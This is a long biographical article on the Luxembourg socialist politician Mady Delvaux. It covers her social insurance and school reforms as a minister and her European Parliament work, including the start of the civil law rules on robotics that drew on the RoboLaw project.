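# Mady Delvaux: Luxembourg minister and Member of the European Parliament

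## From teacher to minister: social insurance, railways and telephones, 1974–2004

Mady Delvaux, also known as Mady Delvaux-Stehres, is a Luxembourg socialist politician who spent about nineteen years in her country's government and then served one term in the European Parliament, from 2014 to 2019. Abroad, she is known mostly for writing the robotics report, which called for civil law rules on robots. The Parliament adopted it in February 2017. Her longer record in Luxembourg covers sickness funds, nursing care and schools.

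Delvaux belongs to the Luxembourg Socialist Workers' Party (LSAP). The Luxembourg government's official handbook, *Le gouvernement du Grand-Duché de Luxembourg* (2009), shows that no party won an outright majority in the Chamber of Deputies at any election from 1945 to 2009, so parties have had to form coalitions. The Christian Social People's Party (CSV) was the senior partner in every government she joined. When she first took office, in 1989, the CSV held 22 of the 60 seats and the LSAP 18. A minister heads a department, and a state secretary is a junior member of the government who works under a minister.

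Members of the European Parliament sit in political groups by party family, not by country, and LSAP members belong to the Socialists and Democrats (S&D). Committees work through a text before the full Parliament votes on it, and the Legal Affairs Committee handles civil law. For each report, a committee appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts it and negotiates the wording with the other groups. Delvaux was rapporteur for the robotics report.

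### Party and city council

Delvaux was born in Luxembourg City on 11 October 1950. She went to the girls' lycée in Esch-sur-Alzette and studied classics at the Sorbonne. She then taught Latin and French at the Lycée Michel Rodange in Luxembourg City until 1989.

She had joined the LSAP in 1974. According to the 2006 edition of the Luxembourg government's handbook, *Le gouvernement du Grand-Duché de Luxembourg*, she was first active in the Socialist Women, then entered the party's steering committee in 1985 and won a seat on the Luxembourg City council in October 1987. In 1989 she headed the LSAP's list in the Centre constituency, came first and went straight into government.

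### Health insurance

From 1989 to 1994, Delvaux was state secretary for health, social security, youth, and physical education and sport. Both editions of the government's handbook list her in that post, as does *Mady Delvaux-Stehres*, a biography published by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. Some biographies mistakenly call her minister of health for those years. The rank affects how much credit she can be given for a reform, because a state secretary does not have the last word on it. The handbook says only that she "began" the reform of health insurance.

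That reform became the law of 27 July 1992. *Assurance maladie*, an overview by the Christian trade union confederation LCGB, identifies it as the source of the basic text on health insurance. The scheme covers employees, the self-employed, pensioners, the unemployed and their families. A later health bill, submitted to the Chambre des Députés in 2010, described the 1992 reform as "structural" and its foundations as largely unchanged. All care providers must work under an agreement with the insurance so that patients have equal access. Doctors keep their freedom to choose treatments and to prescribe. Hospitals work within budgets, on principles close to those of a public service.

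Money was the weak point, and Delvaux faced the problem again as minister of social security. Several occupational funds, including those for blue-collar workers and private white-collar staff, collected contributions under a common Union of Sickness Funds, which had to balance the overall budget. In 1996 it ran a deficit of 862 million Luxembourg francs. On 3 October 1997 the government, employers, unions and care providers met to close the gap. *Quadripartite sickness funds talks break down* (1997), a report from Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working life, notes that the minister of social security chaired the meeting. It does not name her, but Delvaux held the post.

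The unions refused any cut in benefits and would accept higher contributions only as a last resort. The employers wanted patients to pay more of the cost. The government also opposed higher contributions, because they would raise labour costs. The talks collapsed after four hours.

Contribution rates then rose despite the government's objections. The blue-collar rate went from 9.2 to 10.1 per cent of pay, shared between worker and employer, and the white-collar rate from 5.2 to 5.4 per cent. According to Eurofound's *Sickness fund stabilises after contributions are put up* (1997), employers and the government both heavily criticised the decision. It is debatable whether the shortfall was ever alarming. Eurofound's correspondent thought it was not, and pointed to reserves of 2.6 billion francs that other countries might envy. But those reserves were less than 8 per cent of the 34 billion francs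 spent, and the Union was supposed to hold 10 per cent.

### Long-term care insurance

Delvaux became a full minister after the 1994 election, responsible for social security, transport and communications. Her largest project in that role was a new branch of social insurance for people who cannot manage daily life without help.

Luxembourg had no such insurance. According to an article in the magazine forum, written before the reform, social security did not recognise the dependency of old people as a risk. Health insurance and the state each paid part of the cost, under rules that varied with where the person lived.

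The government lodged its dependence insurance bill in October 1996. The original plan followed the German model and sorted people into degrees of dependency. By November 1997 the government had replaced this with a fee-for-service system, in which the insurance pays for the care a person needs, according to Eurofound's *Dependence insurance debated* (1997). Unions and employers agreed that the country should have the insurance but disagreed fundamentally about how to fund it. The start planned for 1998 was delayed.

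On 27 May 1998 the Chamber passed the bill with 55 votes in favour and three abstentions. The law, dated 19 June 1998, took effect on 1 January 1999. Some people called it the "law of the century", according to Eurofound's *New legislation introduces dependency insurance* (1998).

#### Who qualifies

The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi modifiant différentes dispositions du Code des assurances sociales* (2003), an amending bill that prints the law as it then stood, gives the fullest account of the rules. A person qualifies if a physical, mental or psychological illness or disability creates a regular need for someone else's help with the essential acts of life, which the law groups under bodily hygiene, eating and mobility. The need must come to at least three and a half hours a week and be either irreversible or likely to last more than six months.

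Eligibility does not depend on age, although assessors compare a dependent child with a healthy child of the same age and count only the extra help. A diagnosis is not normally enough to qualify, though a regulation could fix a flat number of hours for certain illnesses. Housework does not count towards the threshold, so someone who can wash and eat alone but can no longer shop or clean gets no care hours.

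An assessment unit, which began with 16 full-time doctors, nurses, psychologists, social workers and trainers, examines each applicant. Using a questionnaire and a standard list that sets a time for each act of care, it draws up a care plan in hours. The drafters of the 2003 bill admitted that the unit had always written this plan alone, although it was supposed to write it with the applicant or the family.

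#### What the insurance provides

At home, the insurance pays for up to 24.5 hours a week of help with the essential acts. It can also pay for 2.5 hours of housework, or four if the unit decides they are needed, and up to 12 hours of support such as outings, supervision or a specialised day centre. It also covers advice, equipment and alterations to the home. Residents of care homes are entitled to the same hours of care. In exceptionally serious cases, the limit for essential acts rises to 31.5 hours.

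A person living at home can exchange some of the hours of care for money and use it to pay a relative or neighbour for care instead. The exchange covers the first seven hours a week and half of the next seven, at half the value of the professional care it replaces. Someone entitled to 14 hours could therefore convert ten and a half of them and receive the value of five and a quarter. The rate is deliberately low because the law gives services priority over cash, just as it gives care at home priority over care in an institution. The insurance also pays pension contributions for one carer under 65, up to the level due on the minimum wage.

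#### Who pays

The state budget covers 45 per cent of total spending. A tax on large users of electricity brings in a further part, and most of the rest comes from a contribution of 1 per cent on wages, pensions and other replacement incomes, and income from property. (Eurofound's 1998 article counts the levy and the electricity tax inside the state's 45 per cent. The law lists them separately.)

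This contribution has no upper limit, unlike the one for health insurance. Employees and pensioners may deduct a quarter of the minimum wage before the 1 per cent applies. A worker on the minimum wage pays 0.75 per cent of their income, and someone earning ten times as much pays 0.975 per cent, which makes the levy slightly progressive.

Employers deduct the contributions from wages but add nothing of their own. This was the main point of dispute, and the vote did not settle it. The LCGB insisted that companies should contribute, as they do elsewhere in social security, and wanted employers excluded from the bodies that would run the scheme. Employers answered that they already paid through the state budget. The steelmaker Arbed also escaped the electricity tax because it did not buy its power from the national supplier. By 2003 the law covered any final customer using more than a million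 kilowatt-hours a year, including power that customers generate themselves, which on its face includes a steelworks.

The unions had more success against a clause in the first version of the bill that limited benefits to residents. The government dropped it at their insistence, above all that of the OGB-L confederation, so that cross-border workers who pay in can also draw benefits in the country where they live.

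#### How it held up, and whose work it was

A different coalition, without the LSAP, reviewed the insurance in 2001. Critics found plenty of faults in the detail. The law required home-care services to work day and night, but four years after the scheme began they still could not guarantee night care. Care homes had to report free places so that the most dependent people could have them first. The homes resented this, won a ten-day delay, and ended up reporting only the places nobody wanted. But the review and the resulting amending bill both left the scheme's foundations alone, which counts for more than praise from Delvaux's own party would. The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant réforme de l’assurance dépendance* (2016) later described the scheme as the fifth pillar of social security.

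The forecasts, however, were too low. The government's planners expected about 9,000 users at first and growth of roughly 1.5 per cent a year, which would have brought the number to 13,500 only around 2026. An LSAP leaflet already put it above 13,500 when the party was arguing for a later reform on the grounds that an ageing population threatened the scheme's finances.

It is hard to measure how much of this was Delvaux's doing. She held the ministry when the bill was introduced, when it passed and when the first benefits fell due, and the government's handbook credits her with putting the insurance in place. Eurofound describes endless formal and informal meetings between ministries and interest groups, after which it was difficult to tell who had contributed what. She probably steered through a law that many people had shaped and that nobody opposed by the time it reached the vote.

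### Railways and telephones

Her other two reforms originated in European law. A 1991 directive required member states to give railway companies independent management and to keep separate accounts for track and for running trains. European law also required member states to end national monopolies on telephone calls, generally by 1 January 1998.

According to the handbook, which gives each reform only half a sentence, Delvaux reorganised the railways in line with the directives as minister of transport and liberalised telephone services as minister of communications. The 2006 edition presents the railway reform more clearly as an obligation, with the phrase "a à réorganiser", meaning that she *had to* reorganise them. A minister in that position has some say over timing and terms but very little over the direction, so either reform is weak evidence of what she herself believed about markets.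 She had, however, put European rules into national law well before she helped write them.

### In opposition

The LSAP fell from 17 seats to 13 in the June 1999 election, and the CSV ended its fifteen-year coalition with the socialists to govern with the liberal Democratic Party. Delvaux kept her seat in the Chamber and returned to the city council four months later.

As a deputy, she continued to work on social insurance. *forum* asked her to explain how having children affects women's pensions, and in *La protection vieillesse des femmes* she widened the subject to the old-age insurance of all women. Part of the article describes the British reformer William Beveridge's 1942 plan to cover the whole population rather than only wage earners, pay everyone the same amount regardless of earnings, and run the system through one administration. The care insurance she had just introduced went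 about halfway toward this plan. The hours of care it provided depended on need, not past wages. The social security inspectorate's *Rapport sur le système des soins de santé* (IGSS, 2002) explains that a single body managed it, the same Union of Sickness Funds that ran health insurance. However, people still entered it through the ordinary social insurance system.

Delvaux also sat in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The assembly is made up of members of national parliaments. She joined its culture committee and its monitoring committee, which checks whether member states keep their commitments. In October 2003 she became co-rapporteur for monitoring Turkey, more than ten years before she was rapporteur on robotics.

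The LSAP returned to government after the election of June 2004. Its coalition talks with the CSV took 15 meetings in July, and Delvaux was one of its nine negotiators. On 31 July she became minister of national education and vocational training.

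## Minister of Education: the school reforms of 2004–2013

The primary school law that Delvaux inherited in 2004 dated from 10 August 1912. Parliament had amended it about twenty times without changing its framework, according to the Chambre des Députés' *Rapport de la Commission de l'Education nationale et de la Formation professionnelle* (2009). Her predecessor, the liberal Anne Brasseur, had tabled two bills in 2003 to replace it. Neither survived the change of government, and Delvaux started again.

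Luxembourg had done poorly in the first round of PISA, the OECD's comparison of 15-year-olds' skills, in 2000. The Chamber's education committee later recalled the results as a real shock. Drawing also on the 2003 and 2006 rounds, it concluded that the weaknesses had no single cause. Pupils' results varied with their parents' occupations, and children from immigrant families did markedly worse than the rest. In 2006/07, 4.2 per cent of primary pupils repeated their year, and 20.1 per cent were behind the normal class for their age.

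Luxembourg's schools use Luxembourgish, German and French, which made all this harder. Children learned to read in German, which is close to Luxembourgish, and began written French two years later. That suited children who spoke Luxembourgish at home, but their share in primary and preschool classes fell from 57.8 per cent in 2004/05 to 45.9 per cent in 2009/10, according to the Gouvernement du Grand-Duché de Luxembourg (2025).

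In a September 2006 interview with forum, Delvaux pointed out that MAGRIP, a study from the late 1960s, had already found that the school system worked against social equality. The labour market had changed since then. Thirty years earlier, people with few qualifications could still find work, but now they were competing with better-educated workers from across the border.

### The three laws of February 2009

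Delvaux tabled the main bill in August 2007. The Chamber passed it in January 2009 with two companion bills, and all three became law on 6 February. They cover compulsory schooling, the organisation of schools and school staff. The laws took effect that September.

The laws replaced school years with four learning cycles. Cycle 1 consists of an optional early year and two years of preschool. Cycles 2, 3 and 4 last two years each and cover the former six years of primary school. Teachers now decide every second year, instead of every year, whether pupils move up.

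That decision depends on minimum competence levels, which the ministry set for the end of each cycle. The law defines a competence as the ability to carry out a task using acquired knowledge, skills and attitudes. The ministry sent a first version of the levels to every primary and preschool teacher in December 2006 and received 176 opinions on it. It finished the levels for German, French and mathematics in June 2008.

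New reports show parents how far a child has come towards the minimum. The teachers of each cycle meet weekly as a team. Each school also has a four-year success plan, with measurable goals, that fits its pupils' social conditions. An elected committee, at least two-thirds of it teachers, draws up the plan.

The state also replaced the municipalities as the teachers' employer, and about 3,500 teachers became state civil servants, according to the Ministère de l'Éducation nationale's *Rentrée scolaire 2009* (2009). The committee expected this to eliminate the tedious appointment procedures in local councils. Municipalities remained responsible for school buildings, school transport and the yearly organisation of classes. The state began to allot them teaching hours under a formula, phased in over ten years, that gave more hours to municipalities with greater social needs.

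### One pupil, two years

Under the old system, a six-year-old who spoke Portuguese at home and entered cycle 2 in September 2009 would have followed a one-year programme at the same pace as the rest of her class, then moved up or repeated the year.

Parents now come to the school at the end of each term and receive an interim report without marks. The report describes what their child should be able to do by the end of the cycle and shows her progress on each point. A pupil reaches the minimum in a competence when she can regularly manage a complex task without help in a situation she has not practised.

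Suppose that by the summer of 2010 a pupil is on course in arithmetic but behind in reading German. She still moves on to the second year. Her teachers can put her in a temporary group with other children who need reading practice, or use some of the 54 hours of extra support that each teacher must provide every year. If her difficulties are more serious, they can call in a regional team of psychologists and other specialists.

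Most children then receive an end-of-cycle report certifying that they have reached the minimum levels, and move to cycle 3. If a child is still far behind, the team can give her a third year in cycle 2. The ministry insisted that this was not a classic repeat, since a child who has missed one minimum level has not failed at everything. A child behind in reading, for example, should spend the year on that, without repeating all the arithmetic. A child still short of the minimum after three years gets an individual plan. An exceptionally quick child can finish a cycle in one year.

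How a third year differs from an old-fashioned repeat therefore depends on what the teachers do with the extra time, though the child finishes a year later in both cases.

### Competence and knowledge

Delvaux's case for competence-based teaching started from the observation that a child can recite the multiplication tables and still be unable to use multiplication in a problem. In her foreword to the ministry's 2009 press pack, she denied wanting to replace knowledge with competences. Pupils would still learn grammar, spelling and tables, but schools would also have to teach them to use what they knew.

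Delvaux-Stehres (2007) had argued in an article for *forum* that every good teacher already worked this way. In her account, the obstacle was the syllabus, which prescribed a textbook and the chapters, sometimes even the pages, to cover, so teachers moved on whether or not the class had understood. If the ministry set the goals, it could leave teachers freer to choose how to reach them.

This is a good argument against teaching page by page, but it leaves open how anyone can reliably tell whether a child has acquired a competence. Delvaux admitted that parents would find a textbook easier to follow than progress towards a minimum level. She proposed a portfolio of each pupil's work, and her ministry was building a bank of test questions with the University of Luxembourg.

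Delvaux wanted 95 per cent of children to be able to reach the minimum levels, which also raised fears of lower standards. When forum asked her about this, she replied that the minimum should take up only 60 to 70 per cent of teaching time, and that teachers could use the rest to push strong pupils further and help weak ones catch up. She conceded that this would be a huge change for primary teachers, who could no longer teach everything to the whole class at once.

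### How much German, how much French?

Delvaux wanted to keep all three languages but stop demanding the same level in each from every pupil. She adopted the Common European Framework, a scale that runs from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most advanced. Testing pupils on this scale showed that a Luxembourg diploma was a poor guide to its holder's language skills. In a French test of 240 final-year secondary pupils, 10 per cent reached C2, while 20 per cent reached only B1, three levels lower.

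In 2006 Delvaux was inclined to let students make up for a weak language with a strong one, at least in technical secondary schools. Between 2007 and 2009 her ministry carried out a language action plan with 66 measures, including assessing reading, listening, speaking and writing separately in lower secondary classes. By the end of 2012 she thought the plan had gone in the right direction but not far enough. She asked *forum* whether Luxembourg could accept the consequences of refusing a diploma to a young person who was ready for university but had gaps in one of the three languages.

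She was much less sure which language children should learn to read in. She said that teaching them to read in French and German at once worked for children who spoke one of the two at home, but most pupils in Luxembourg did not. Starting in Luxembourgish, she argued, would add a spelling system to learn without removing the need for German or French. She thought German was perhaps not the best choice for speakers of Romance languages, but separate French and German streams might split the school in two, and French spelling is hard for Portuguese children even when they speak French. She reached no firm conclusion, saying after more than eight years in office, "It's a debate we are beginning to have."

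### Objections and replies

Delvaux's sharpest early quarrel was with the secondary teachers' unions over working time. She wanted coordination with colleagues to count as part of a teacher's job, and suggested that teachers who refused could teach an extra hour instead. When asked whether a teacher who only taught was a bad teacher, she said yes, an answer she regretted.

She complained to *forum* that these unions talked more about their members' interests than about teaching. But she accepted blame for poor communication. After touring the secondary schools, she was shocked at how badly they and the ministry communicated. Schools sent in opinions on draft texts, got no response and concluded that nobody had read them.

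The primary school bill had an easier passage. The professional chambers, which represent occupational groups and give opinions on bills, mostly welcomed it. Their complaints were about how it would run:

| Objection | The law, or Delvaux's reply |
|---|---|
| The civil servants' chamber saw many new duties and no incentive to take them on. | Cycle coordinators teach fewer hours. |
| The Chamber of Commerce wanted each school to have a head. | Teachers elect a committee president for five years. The ministry promised to consider full-time heads for large schools in 2012. |
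| The private employees' chamber expected bureaucracy and slow decisions. | Delvaux later promised new forms and fewer needless tasks, but still wanted short records of team decisions. |

The fear of bureaucracy lasted the longest. A year after the start, members of the education committee described paperwork as a recurring complaint, according to the Chambre des Députés' *Procès-verbal de la réunion du 16 septembre 2010* (2010). In her answer, Delvaux in effect conceded that some of it had been unnecessary.

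The liberal Democratic Party (DP), then in opposition, pressed two other points and later got its way on both. It wanted a single course on values to replace the choice between religious instruction and moral education, but the committee's majority rejected its amendments. In 2010 it also asked for a closer look at letting families choose which language their children learn to read in.

Parents had less to say in the formal consultation, but the new law gave them a role in running schools, which the old law had not mentioned. They now elect representatives, who give an opinion on the success plan. Parents must also attend meetings about their own child's progress.

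### Vocational training and new schools

The Chamber passed a separate vocational training law in late 2008. It reorganised 118 courses into three levels: a three-year certificate, mostly in the workplace, for pupils with learning difficulties; a three-year vocational diploma; and a four-year technician's diploma. Trainees earn each qualification in units made up of modules and demonstrate their skills in practical projects of up to three days. More than 650 people from schools and the trades worked on the programmes, and the first 19 courses started in 2010.

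Delvaux also used new schools to try out new approaches. A 2005 law created a pilot secondary school, the Neie Lycée, and public schools began to offer the international baccalaureate, which gave pupils who were weak in one language another way to finish school. A law of May 2009 set up a Second Chance School for young dropouts. Another pilot school, Eis Schoul, was criticised so fiercely that *forum* asked her in 2012 whether she had lost her nerve. She said she still believed in pilot projects but was more cautious about approving them while teachers had so many other changes to absorb.

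### The secondary school bill

Delvaux began introducing competence-based teaching in the lower secondary classes in 2007, with 13 pilot schools. Reforming the upper classes, which lead to the final diploma, required a new law. In 2009 she promised to publish a policy paper and consult broadly before any restructuring. The paper was out by 2010, and she presented it to the Chamber, teachers, pupils and students. The language of instruction was a recurring topic in the many written opinions it drew.

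The resulting bill, the *Projet de loi portant sur l'enseignement secondaire*, divided secondary education into "classical" and "general" branches. Classical pupils would choose among four sections from the third-to-last year. General pupils would specialise gradually, choosing first among five sections and later among nine. All pupils would do a supervised project in their second-to-last year, and the lower general classes would have a weekly tutoring lesson.

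The bill made only cautious changes on two points important to Delvaux. General pupils could take a basic course in German or French, aiming for B2, if they took the advanced course, aiming for C1, in the other. Classical pupils still had to aim for C1 in both. Under her 2009 plan, they would have needed near-native command of only one language and a university entrance level in the rest.

The bill also kept marks out of 60, a pass at 30 and an annual mark calculated as an average. In 2006 Delvaux had told *forum* that an average mark means nothing, and she had hoped to bring in a radically new system before the next election. The bill added separate assessments by competence in languages and mathematics, but only in the lower classes. After years of consultation, Delvaux may simply have learned how much change secondary schools would accept.

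The government fell in July 2013, before Delvaux's secondary education bill could pass, and an early election followed in October. The LSAP stayed in power in a new coalition with the DP and the Greens, but the education ministry went to the DP's Claude Meisch, who succeeded Delvaux on 4 December 2013. A general reform of secondary education became law under him only in August 2017. At least its division into classical and general schools is the same as in her bill.

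### What became of the primary school reform

It is hard to tell whether the 2009 laws helped pupils learn. The whole country switched at once, which left no schools under the old system for comparison. The ministry also postponed the national tests due at the start of cycle 3 in 2009/10 so that teachers could concentrate on the changes, which meant losing a measurement of the last children taught entirely under the old rules. When a deputy asked for outside evaluation in September 2010, Delvaux replied that the ministry was still considering how to evaluate the reform and that it was too early to judge the teaching side in depth. For 2012, the ministry had planned a first assessment of how the new schools were working.

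Later figures are discouraging, though they do not isolate the reform's effect. University of Luxembourg data, which the government cited in 2025, show that about 22 per cent of pupils spend an extra year in a cycle at least once. The 2006/07 figure of 20.1 per cent counted pupils who were behind at a given moment, so the two are not strictly comparable, but they give no sign that the cycles made falling behind rare. Only 14 per cent of Portuguese-speaking pupils go on to classical secondary school, against 38 per cent of those who speak Luxembourgish at home. The population changed greatly in the meantime, and the gap might have been wider without the reform, but its main promise of equal opportunity is plainly unfulfilled.

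The 2009 law on the organisation of schools is still in force, with its four cycles, minimum levels and teaching teams. Under Meisch, Parliament replaced the success plans with school development plans in 2017 and put a director in charge of each region. The same year, it removed religion teachers from the law's definition of teaching staff. The timetable now includes a common subject called life and society.

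The largest change lets parents choose whether their child learns to read in French or German, a question Delvaux left open. The Chamber passed it on 3 December 2025 in the *Projet de loi modifiant la loi modifiée du 6 février 2009* (Chambre des Députés, 2025). The class teacher makes a recommendation at the end of cycle 1, but the parents decide. Children split into language groups for reading, languages and mathematics and stay together for everything else, which partly addresses Delvaux's worry about two separate school careers.

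Meisch's ministry first tested the idea in four schools from 2022. By 2025 the trial covered 17 class groups and 250 pupils in cycle 2, and researchers compared their test results with those of similar pupils elsewhere. Children who learned to read in French did as well or better. The share spending an extra year in cycle 2 fell from 21.1 per cent, the average of the previous eight years, to 15.6 per cent. That was 20 children out of 128, about seven fewer than at the old rate, and so small a difference could be due to chance. A second round of results strengthened the case. The rate fell to 13.67 per cent, just below the national rate of 14.19 per cent, according to Chronicle.lu's *ALPHA evaluation reports show 35% drop in school cycle repetition* (2026). Teachers estimated that 48.6 per cent of pupils nationally would do better starting in French.

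Not all teachers are convinced. In a press review by SCRIPT (2025), the ministry's research and innovation service, the union representative Joëlle Damé says that learning to read and write in French will help some children slightly at most, and will not lead to greater fairness. The law has applied to the last preschool year since September 2026. Parents across the country will make their first choice by the end of this school year, and the first of those children will finish primary school under the new system in 2032/33.

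## The European Parliament and how robotics became her file, 2014–2016

Luxembourg elects six members of the European Parliament. In May 2014, less than six months after leaving the education ministry, Delvaux won the LSAP's only seat. She received 33,323 votes, the ninth-highest total in the country, according to *LSAP*, the official results page for the party on elections.public.lu. The LSAP took 11.75 per cent of the vote, while the CSV took 37.65 per cent and three seats.

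### Committees, certificates and cash

*Mady Delvaux*, the European Parliament's official record of her posts, shows that she became a vice-chair of the Legal Affairs Committee on 7 July 2014. She held the post until she left Parliament in July 2019, except for a few days in January 2017 when Parliament refilled its posts at mid-term. As a substitute on the Economic and Monetary Affairs Committee, she could take part in its work but vote only in place of an absent member. From March 2018 she was a full member of a special committee on financial crimes, tax evasion and tax avoidance. She also sat on the small advisory committee that guides members on Parliament's code of conduct and assesses suspected breaches.

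One of Delvaux's first laws made it easier to use birth and marriage certificates in another EU country. People who moved often needed an apostille, an official stamp confirming that a certificate was genuine, and then had to pay for a certified translation. She was rapporteur for the last stage of the regulation, which abolished the apostille for such documents between member states and created multilingual forms that people can attach to a certificate, often sparing them the translation. Parliament approved it in June 2016, and it has applied since February 2019. The receiving country must accept that a marriage certificate is authentic, but it still decides under its own law whether to recognise the marriage.

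Delvaux worked on cash controls through the economic committee. Since 2007, travellers carrying €10,000 or more in cash across the EU's outer border had been required to declare it. Delvaux and the Spanish socialist Juan Fernando López Aguilar jointly drafted Parliament's position on a stricter law, and two committees backed it by 55 votes to three. According to EU Reporter, members wanted a definition of cash that included gold, precious stones and anonymous prepaid cards, compulsory disclosure of money sent as cargo, and a power for officials to hold smaller sums temporarily if they suspected a crime.

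The full Parliament passed the law in September 2018 by 625 votes to 39. The law keeps the €10,000 threshold but widens the definition of cash, as Wahl (2019) explains in *New Regulation on Cash Controls*. The S&D Group's *Parliament backs new rules on cash entering and leaving the EU* says gold was included because criminals adapt to controls by moving to other assets that are just as hard to trace. The Commission can add further assets without a new law.

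In both cases the European Commission had written the proposal, and Delvaux's job was to improve it and find a majority for it. But the Commission had made no proposal on robotics.

### The workshop

Delvaux had no background in robotics and said so. "I am not a scientist," she told the robot-law researcher Yueh-Hsuan Weng in *A European perspective on robot law* (2016), though she added that new technologies fascinated her. Less than three months later, in Robohub's *The Robot Economy* (2016), she said that she had known nothing about robots, disliked science fiction and had started out a bit sceptical, but that writing the report had made her friendlier to the technology.

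Delvaux told Weng that her work on robotics began at a workshop in autumn 2014, where she heard about RoboLaw, an EU-funded research project on the law of robots. She found the results inspiring and thought it would be a shame not to follow them up, so she lobbied her colleagues on the Legal Affairs Committee to set up a working group.

She did not name the workshop, but it was almost certainly the one her committee held on the afternoon of 24 September 2014. The committee had commissioned papers on five legal topics for the new term, published as *Upcoming Issues of EU Law* (Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2014). Andrea Bertolini and Erica Palmerini, of the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, wrote the paper on robotics. Palmerini coordinated RoboLaw, which had released its guidelines two days before the workshop. Robotics therefore reached Delvaux through ordinary committee business,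 less than three months into her term, and the committee was not obliged to take it any further.

### What RoboLaw had found

RoboLaw brought together specialists in law, engineering and philosophy in 2012. It cost €1.9 million, of which the Commission paid €1.4 million, according to Robohub's *Robot jurisprudence* (2014), a reprint from *The Economist*. The researchers compared the law in several European countries, the United States, Japan and China, according to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects. They looked at safety, liability, intellectual property, data protection, and whether a machine could make contracts. None of these countries had a law written specially for robots. The researchers then studied automated cars, surgical robots, prostheses and care robots in detail.

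Bertolini and Palmerini's main advice to the committee was to avoid a single law for all robots. A vacuum cleaner and a driverless car can both work unattended, but they pose very different dangers. The two argued that the case for new rules should depend chiefly on how a machine affects people and their rights, and less on its ability to act autonomously or learn.

Much of their paper is about who pays when something goes wrong. Under a 1985 EU directive, a producer is liable for a defective product even if nobody was at fault. The injured person still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, which can mean a long and costly lawsuit. Bertolini and Palmerini argued that this system had not noticeably made products safer, and that fear of unpredictable claims could keep useful machines off the market.

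They proposed to separate safety from compensation. Expert bodies would set detailed technical standards for each type of machine and keep them up to date, and no producer could sell a machine that didn't meet them. Insurance or a public fund would compensate the injured. With driverless cars, for instance, the owner's insurer could pay the victim, and the law could exempt the producer of a certified car from lawsuits.

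With an artificial hand, the same fault might make the wearer drop a glass or lose control of a car, so a producer can hardly estimate the cost of future claims. There are also too few wearers for a healthy insurance market. The researchers therefore preferred a no-fault fund instead, financed by a levy on producers and perhaps a state subsidy. A victim would have to show only that the accident involved the prosthesis.

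Bertolini and Palmerini recommended compulsory training and a European certificate for surgeons who use robots. Patients would sue the surgeon or the hospital, and the hospital could then claim against the manufacturer. Care robots would carry a recorder, like an aircraft's black box. They also suggested that in some cases the law might treat a care robot as a legal person, as it does a company, with its own money to pay for damage. This was an early form of the electronic personality that later made Delvaux's report famous. They presented legal personhood as a practical tool that implied nothing about the robot's nature, and conceded that insurance could achieve some of the same results.

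### The working group

The explanatory statement in Delvaux's draft, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), dates the committee's decision to form the working group to 20 January 2015. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) also gives January 2015, and adds that the group met ten times between May 2015 and September 2016. Some accounts date the group to 2014, perhaps because they confuse it with the workshop.

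Delvaux chaired the working group on robotics and artificial intelligence. Its task was to inform members, put them in touch with experts and do preparatory work for civil law rules, according to the European Parliament's *Working Group on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*. Every political group had a representative on it, which gave her a chance to learn early what the other groups would accept.

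Her recollections are broadly right but slightly inaccurate in detail. She told Robohub that the group met monthly and that these meetings resulted in the report. The group met ten times in 17 months, or about once every seven weeks, and at least two of those meetings, in June and September 2016, took place after the draft came out. She also remembered members from the committees on employment, civil liberties and industry, but the explanatory statement names employment, industry and the internal market. The Civil Liberties Committee dealt with the report later, when other committees gave their opinions, so she may have confused the two stages.

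The group heard scientists, lawyers and interested organisations. Bertolini was among the experts who advised members. In an article that EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, republished from Parliament, he called for a European robotics agency to develop common technical standards. Delvaux's draft also asked for an agency. She kept up her connection with Pisa, where the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna announced in March 2016 that she would speak at the opening of its summer school on regulating robotics. She called RoboLaw's results the cornerstone of Parliament's work. That seems fair, and it means that one team of researchers had an unusually large influence on how Parliament first understood the problem.

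Parliament's Science and Technology Options Assessment panel (STOA) commissions research for members. At the Legal Affairs Committee's request, it launched a study of the ethics of "cyber-physical systems", meaning networked computers, robots and artificial intelligence that act on the physical world. Van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos (2016) write that the study was meant to supply evidence to Delvaux's group, but STOA published it in June 2016, after her draft. Members may have seen findings earlier, and the finished study could still inform the amendments. One amendment cited it for an estimate that digital technology could add €1.25 trillion in value to European manufacturing.

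### What is a robot, and why an EU law?

Delvaux set out her first thoughts in April 2015, before the group had met, in an interview by Parliament carried by EuropaWire (2015). She said a definition of a robot was very hard to find. She intended to cover industrial machines, surgical robots, drones, cars, vacuum cleaners, intelligent fridges and artificial intelligence in general, though only one type at a time. Androids were her last concern. She said she knew where the group would start but not where it would end.

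This was more a list than a definition, and it mixed machines with software. By January 2017 she had settled on a narrower definition. In EU Reporter's *Rise of the #robots*, she defined robots as physical machines with sensors and connections that let them gather data, which excluded software without a body. She also excluded weapons.

Delvaux argued for European rules because the existing ones had gaps. The EU's machinery directive already applied to industrial robots, but as she described it, it covered matters such as speed and not the machine's intelligence. Nobody had settled who was liable for an accident, how to protect the personal data that robots collect, or how to keep hackers out. She wanted more testing to find out what accidents might happen when robots and people shared a space. She also wanted everyone to be able to afford robots if they made life easier, a concern one might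 expect from the minister who had introduced care insurance.

She was just as worried about industry. The United States, China, South Korea and Japan had ambitious programmes, and she warned that without a legal framework, foreign robots would invade the European market. She accepted that automation would destroy some jobs but expected it to create others, and hoped it would bring factories back to Europe. Bertolini and Palmerini had also argued at the workshop that a country slow to build an industry would end up using machines designed to other people's standards, and that cheaper automated production could draw companies back from low-wage countries.

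Driverless cars were her favourite example of the need to act. She told Weng that the Vienna Convention on road traffic was incompatible with higher levels of automation, so the law had to change before manufacturers could test their cars on public roads. The example is awkward because the convention is a United Nations treaty, which the EU cannot rewrite alone. Liability was a better example, because a car maker would face different risks in each member state if their liability rules differed.

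### Asking the Commission for a law

As a member of the European Parliament, Delvaux could not table a bill as she could when she was a minister in Luxembourg. With few exceptions, only the Commission may propose EU legislation, which Parliament and the national governments then amend and adopt. The Commission was paying for robotics research, but there was no draft law on robots for Parliament to amend.

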